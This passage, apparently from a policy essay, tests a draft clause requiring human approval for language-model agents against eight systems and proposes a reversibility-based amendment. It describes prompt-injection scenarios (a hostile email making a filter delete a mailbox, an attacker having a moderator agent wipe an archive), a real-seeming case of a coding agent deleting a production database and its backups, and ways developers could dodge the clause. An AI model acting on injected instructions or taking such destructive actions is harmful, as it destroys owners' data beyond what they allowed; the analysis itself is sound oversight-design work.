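> 2. An agent is software in which a language model chooses which tools to use. It counts as reading anything that reaches it through another agent or a stored file, and as able to do anything that an agent it instructs can do.
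> 3. An agent is supervised if a person approves the exact content of each such message or change before it takes effect.

### Eight systems under the clause

The results depend on these assumptions about each system. The spam filter and the browser don't use a language model. The mail assistant answers messages by itself, and the travel assistant follows Meta's design, with a person confirming every booking. The online shop's customer-service bot can look up and cancel orders, but the shop's software limits it to the logged-in customer's orders. The internal coding agent reads only vetted material and can change production systems. The research agent studies a stored collection of public papers and runs code in a sandbox for weeks, with no private data and no internet access.

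The group has three agents. One reads the web and writes notes, another combines the notes with confidential sales figures, and the last emails the resulting report to clients.

| System | Properties | Result | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | A, B, C-change | Not covered | Correct |
| Web browser | A, B, C-send, C-change | Not covered | Correct |
| Mail assistant | A, B, C-send | Caught: a person must approve replies | Correct |
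| Travel assistant | A, B, C-send, C-change | Caught, and already complies | Correct |
| Customer-service bot | A, B, C-change | Caught: staff must approve cancellations | Needless |
| Internal coding agent | B, C-change | Not caught | Missed |
| Research agent | A | Not caught | Correct for injection, missed if the aim is to limit autonomy |
| Group of agents | A, B and C-send, spread over three agents | Caught: a person must approve the emails | Correct |

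Only the definition in paragraph 2 keeps the spam filter outside the clause. If its maker adds a language model that answers "spam" or "not spam", and fixed code moves the message, the filter is still not an agent. The sender of a hostile email could then get it into the inbox but do little else. If the model can instead call a delete function on any message in the mailbox, the filter becomes an agent and the clause applies. It should, because a stranger's email could then make the filter delete everything. Likewise, a browser comes under the clause once its maker builds in an assistant that can click and type.

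The clause covers the group only because of the second sentence of paragraph 2. The agent that sends the emails has no web access and can't open the sales figures, but it receives text from both. Without that sentence, a developer could avoid the clause by splitting any forbidden agent into three.

The customer-service bot shows the drawback of a general threshold. A cancelled order can be hard to restore if the shop has already sold the goods to someone else, so staff would have to approve a cancellation that the customer asked for, even though a malicious customer could harm only his own order. As the waiting-list incident suggests, requiring approval would be justified if the shop's software did not separate customers' records.

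The clause's most serious miss is the coding agent, which could wipe a production database by mistake, as PocketOS's agent did. The clause would not apply because no outsider can write to the agent. Aguirre would care more than Meta about the research agent. Lawmakers who want to limit how long a capable agent works alone need a separate provision on approval and running time. The clause would also not have applied on paper to OpenAI's test agents if assessors had trusted the agents' isolation.

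A developer who wanted to avoid the clause would probably first exploit the word "business". Acting as a private person, he could publish a free agent and leave users to connect it to their mailboxes. A vendor could supply an agent with approvals switched on and a large button to turn them off. The vendor would not literally be supplying an unsupervised agent, and a private user who pressed the button would not be breaking the clause.

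### One amendment

The coding agent and the customer-service bot both suggest changing 1(b), which depends on the presence of untrusted material and on the vague phrase "hard to undo". The amendment deletes 1(b) and adds this paragraph:

> Regardless of what it reads, an agent also needs supervision to change anything outside its session, unless the owner can fully reverse the change at any time in the next 48 hours.

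The period matches the delay that Railway now applies to deletions. The table shows the effect on the two problem cases and two new ones, a forum moderator and a heating controller. The moderator is the spam-removing agent described earlier, working on a forum that keeps deleted posts for 48 hours. The heating controller is an agent that sets a building's temperature based on readings from the building's own sensors.

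| System | First version | Amended version | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal coding agent | Not caught | Caught for changes that the company can't reverse | Better |
| Customer-service bot | Caught | Not caught if the shop reserves cancelled goods for 48 hours | Better |
| Forum moderator | Caught, since deletions become permanent | Not caught | Worse if nobody checks the forum for days |
| Heating controller | Not caught | Caught, since nobody can recover the fuel | Worse |

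The coding agent can now work through the night on changes that the company can roll back. To delete a database, it has to wait for a person to approve or use a host that delays the deletion. The shop can either pay staff to approve cancellations or reserve the goods for two days, and many shops would find reserving cheaper. Results for the other six systems stay the same.

The forum is worse off because the amended clause works only if someone notices the damage in time. An attacker could have the agent delete the archive on a Friday evening, and a club whose volunteers check the forum once a week would find out too late. The heating controller shows that "fully reverse" is too strict for small, routine effects. An exception for minor changes would fix that, but it would bring back the kind of judgement the amendment was meant to remove.

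Proof also becomes more demanding, because an inventory of tools can't show whether an owner can reverse a change. Someone has to delete a test record and restore it. PocketOS had backups, but they were stored on the volume that the agent deleted.

The amendment is still worth making, because it covers a kind of accident that has already happened and gives owners a way to comply without constant approval prompts. A drafter could limit the damage to the forum by requiring a longer period, perhaps 30 days, for agents that read untrusted material. The eight systems are a weak test of either version, since a drafter who knows the cases can adjust the wording until it gives the right results. The two new systems immediately exposed faults in the amended clause, so a regulator should test it on agents its drafters have never seen.
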